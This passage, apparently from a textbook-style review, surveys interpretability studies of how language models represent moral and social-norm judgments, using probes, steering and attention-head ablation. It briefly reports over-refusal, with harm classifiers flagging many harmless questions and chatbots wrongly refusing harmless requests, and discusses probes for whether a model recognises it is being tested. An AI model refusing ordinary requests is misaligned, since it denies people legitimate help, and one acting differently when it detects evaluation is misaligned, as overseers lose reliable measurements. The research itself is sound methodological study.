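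Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested doesn't settle the matter, because the question suggests the answer.

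## Evidence from inside the model

Asking a model whether it recognises a test can suggest the answer, so researchers can instead look for signs of recognition in the model's activations. They can study norms in the same way. Because these methods require access to activations, most of the evidence comes from open models of modest size.

### Reading a direction and then changing it

At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers $h$ for every token of the text. To build an internal classifier, a researcher records these numbers for many acceptable and unacceptable acts. The simplest kind subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction $v$, and scores a new sentence by how far its activations lie along it:

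$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{unacceptable}} - \bar h_{\text{acceptable}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{unacceptable}} - \bar h_{\text{acceptable}} \rVert}, \qquad s = v \cdot h.$$

Researchers often report the classifier's success as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unacceptable act scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

To find out whether the model also uses this information, the researcher changes the activations while the model is running, either by adding the direction (steering) or by removing it:

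$$h' = h + \alpha v \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \quad \text{(removal)}.$$

If steering with the direction makes the model condemn the seated passenger and removing the direction makes it more lenient, the direction affects the verdict. Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the researcher should also try random directions of the same size.

### The "moral direction" in BERT

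Early work mostly read directions in a model's internal representations without testing whether the model used them. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) scored actions this way, and one of its two sets of scores put "be moral" on the same side as "pollute". Schramowski, Turan and colleagues developed the method further in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). They put verbs such as "steal" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", used a version of BERT to turn the questions into numbers, and took the direction along which these numbers varied most.

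The resulting scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes/no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4, so the direction didn't depend only on the word "kill". But "eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "eating humans", while the online participants gave it 0.8.

Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs that earlier work rated as clearly positive, neutral or negative. When they used random verbs instead, the correlation with people's answers was moderate at best. They also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, which made its text less toxic. The filtering result shows that the scores are useful, but not that BERT or GPT-2 relied on the direction for its own predictions.

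### Subject matter, judgment and cue words

Suppose a classifier learns to separate "She stole another passenger's wallet" from "She glanced at the timetable". It may be detecting wrongful acts, moral subject matter, or the word "stole". The following sentences distinguish between these explanations. The scores are invented.

| Sentence | Moral subject | Wrongful act | Form of "steal" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
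| She stole another passenger's wallet | yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| She slipped another passenger's wallet into her own bag | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| She refused to steal another passenger's wallet | yes | no | yes | 0.8 |
| She handed another passenger's lost wallet back | yes | no | no | 0.3 |
| She stole a glance at the timetable | no | no | yes | 0.6 |
| She glanced at the timetable | no | no | no | 0.1 |

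The top and bottom rows are easy to separate, as all three explanations predict, so the rows between them are more informative. With the subject and the cue word held constant, a wrongful act raises the score by 0.15 on average (0.1 in one comparison and 0.2 in the other). Moral subject matter raises it by 0.20 on average, and a form of "steal" raises it by 0.47, so this classifier mostly detects that word.

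A real test would need dozens of sentences of each kind, matched for length and checked by people. It should also include sentences about misfortune, such as "She lost her wallet on the bus", because a classifier may respond to anything bad, not just to wrongdoing. For social norms, it should include breaches that are not crimes, such as staying seated while an elderly woman stands.

Cue words can mislead classifiers that detect harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested such classifiers on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", and they flagged 40–80% of the questions. A useful check is to train a second classifier on the words alone. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), this kind of classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 on one set of requests, compared with 0.88–0.93 for classifiers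 trained on activations. On a second set, written by other people, the advantage of the activation-trained classifiers shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The activations contained information beyond the vocabulary, but much of the advantage depended on how the test set was built.

### How 14 models judge morals, manners and bad luck

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated the three explanations in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 227 pairs of short phrases, and the two phrases in each pair differ by at most a few words. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. In one etiquette pair, a guest either greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the use of evidence, and 40 describe things, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought.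 Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories.

The researchers ended each phrase in either "is morally" or just "is", so they could remove the cue word "morally" without changing the content. They measured the verdict much as the Moral Bias Probe does, by subtracting the total probability of 14 disapproving words from that of 14 approving ones.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that produce the verdict. An *attention head* is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how much the verdict changed. They had already used other moral sentences to pick ten heads per model.

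These heads accounted for no larger a share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners, prudence, taste or evidence, which suggests that they don't specialise in morality. The ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten random heads, so they weren't merely responding to it.

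The heads seem to help distinguish good from bad in general, including whether someone has breached a norm. In the prompts without "morally", they were just as involved when a person won or lost a raffle and nobody's conduct was in question.

The models did use these heads. When the prompt contained "morally", disabling all ten removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, disabling them removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1–3%. Most of the preference remained without the ten heads, so they are only part of the mechanism that produces it.

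The cue-word explanation fits a different kind of internal evidence. Researchers often use a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split activations into simpler patterns called features. Liga and colleagues had found features that separated moral from neutral prompts. In the new test, these features responded to descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" at 70–99% of their level for moral phrases. Removing "morally" cut their response to moral phrases to 1–33% of its former level. Calling them moral features would therefore have been a mistake. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so they may have missed other features.

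The same study gives an example of information that is present in a model but has little effect on its verdicts. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models gave the annotators' standard, such as morality or manners, the highest probability 81–92% of the time. A classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy, but it did equally well with ten random heads, so this result doesn't show that the ten heads have a special role in telling morals from manners. In seven of eight smaller models, removing or exchanging a direction associated with moral words weakened the moral verdicts by only 2–11%.

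The evidence covers short English phrases, and even the instruction-tuned models received them as plain text, not as part of a conversation. When the models chose between two lettered options, only about half showed a larger effect from disabling the ten heads than from disabling any of the random sets. The results may not extend to large chatbots or to agents that book seats.

### Moral content and the judgments it affects

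Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, seem to find more separation between morality and social norms. They built directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, using breaches of social convention as a control. All seven base models separated the five kinds of moral content from the control, though the reported lower bound for the AUC, 0.55, is barely above chance. This result is compatible with the 14-model study, because a model can represent the difference between cruelty and bad manners while using the same components to judge both.

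In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, steering along a direction moved the matching questionnaire score steadily up or down. This is causal evidence that the directions affect answers. But a direction that made the model agree with any statement could also raise the score. Reverse-keyed items would help rule this out, as would checking whether steering toward care leaves the loyalty score unchanged.

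A direction can also affect judgments it should not affect. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 statements about good and bad acts, each in versions with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult".

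The ratings alone show that the model mixes up morality and grammar. Cho and colleagues found a cause by intervening on the moral direction in its activations, which corrected the confusion. They reversed the moral component because removing it had not worked reliably. The model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's throughout, so a researcher who tested only morality would have missed the problem.

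### How much a direction depends on its prompt

Choices other than the example sentences also shape a direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers obtain such a direction by comparing activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with activations on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task text in all of them. He scored each resulting direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts.

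Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, stable differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in these scores. Much of the rest came from interactions between model and framing, meaning that different framings ranked the models differently. The score tended to rise with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and to fall for the other 15. A researcher who used only one pair could therefore have reported either trend, depending on the pair.

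The generalizability coefficient for one pair of framings and one sample of test prompts was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a sound comparison would need about nine pairs of framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest.

The 0.8% describes differences between four related models on a score for test recognition. It is not the share of a direction that is real, and it doesn't measure how much of a norm a model encodes, since the study didn't measure norms. The coefficients for two other model families differed considerably but were also low.

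The warning about method applies to norms, because researchers build norm directions from the same kind of contrast. BERT's direction, for example, changed with the verbs. Noël's directions from different framings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. More encouragingly, the 14-model study found similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 between directions built from moral pairs and directions built from pairs about other norms. But those directions shared their framing and differed in content, so they don't show how much a norm direction would change with the framing. Researchers could measure this by crossing several lists of acts with several ways of asking about them.

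Noël also found that a text-only classifier could separate the 400 test prompts almost perfectly (AUC 0.993), because most of the evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions and the other prompts were real user requests. When he rebuilt one earlier study's directions with scrambled labels, they still reached 70–116% of the study's published scores. Norm researchers should run the same control, since a classifier that does well with scrambled labels is probably detecting the format of the prompts.

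A direction can still tell us something about a single model. If adding it changes the model's verdicts and adding a random direction doesn't, then it affects that model's verdicts, even if its score is a poor way to compare models.

### Moral reasoning from step to step

Models that reason before answering have many sets of activations to examine. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models judge scenarios in four written steps. At each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. The highest-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time and stayed the same throughout in only 16–18% of answers.

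These changes may be smaller than they sound. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the theory with the highest average at each step received only 23 to 29. A shift of a few points could therefore count as a switch from duty to utility.

The researchers trained internal classifiers on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict the division of points. The best classifiers had 17–22% less error than a baseline given only the step. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, but many other layers did nearly as well, so these results don't show where moral reasoning happens.

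Before steering, answers that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate in both models. Steering widened this gap from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama these answers went from 1.3 points more accurate to 0.2 points less accurate. Only the steered models ran in compressed form, so compression may have caused some of the change. The study shows that activations contain some information about the style of moral argument, but not that this information determines the verdict.

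### When answers, actions and activations disagree

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that in three chatbots, activations at the end of a user's request mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Even when a model wrongly refused a harmless request, the earlier activations resembled those for other harmless requests.

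Steering experiments supported this interpretation. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request made the models more likely to answer that the request could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their answer about harm. A model's refusal to discuss the seated passenger may likewise reveal little about how it evaluates him.

Zhao and colleagues call the earlier signal the model's internal belief, but the evidence doesn't establish that. An internal classifier is trained on labels that people supply, and its output is another measurement with its own errors. Researchers shouldn't trust that output over the model's answers merely because it comes from inside the model.

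Suppose a model says that staying seated is fine but finds seats for elderly travellers when it makes bookings, and a classifier labels its activations as a breach of the norm. The classifier may be detecting old age or an unpleasant situation. It may also have found real information about the norm that doesn't affect the model's answer, perhaps because training taught the model to avoid criticising users. When making bookings, the model might just be following the company's instructions.

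The researcher can test the classifier on sentences like those in the table, then remove the direction and repeat both tasks. If the bookings become less considerate and the stated verdict stays the same, the direction affects the model's conduct but not its verdict. If neither changes, the model may not use the information the classifier found, or it may be able to produce the same result another way, and the researcher can't easily tell which by removing the direction.

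Internal evidence is most useful for explaining a result that the model's answers and actions have already established, and for suggesting where that result might not hold. It may show that a model's verdict on the passenger depends on the word "elderly" and could change when a booking gives only a date of birth. But a company choosing a travel assistant should give most weight to what the model does with realistic bookings.
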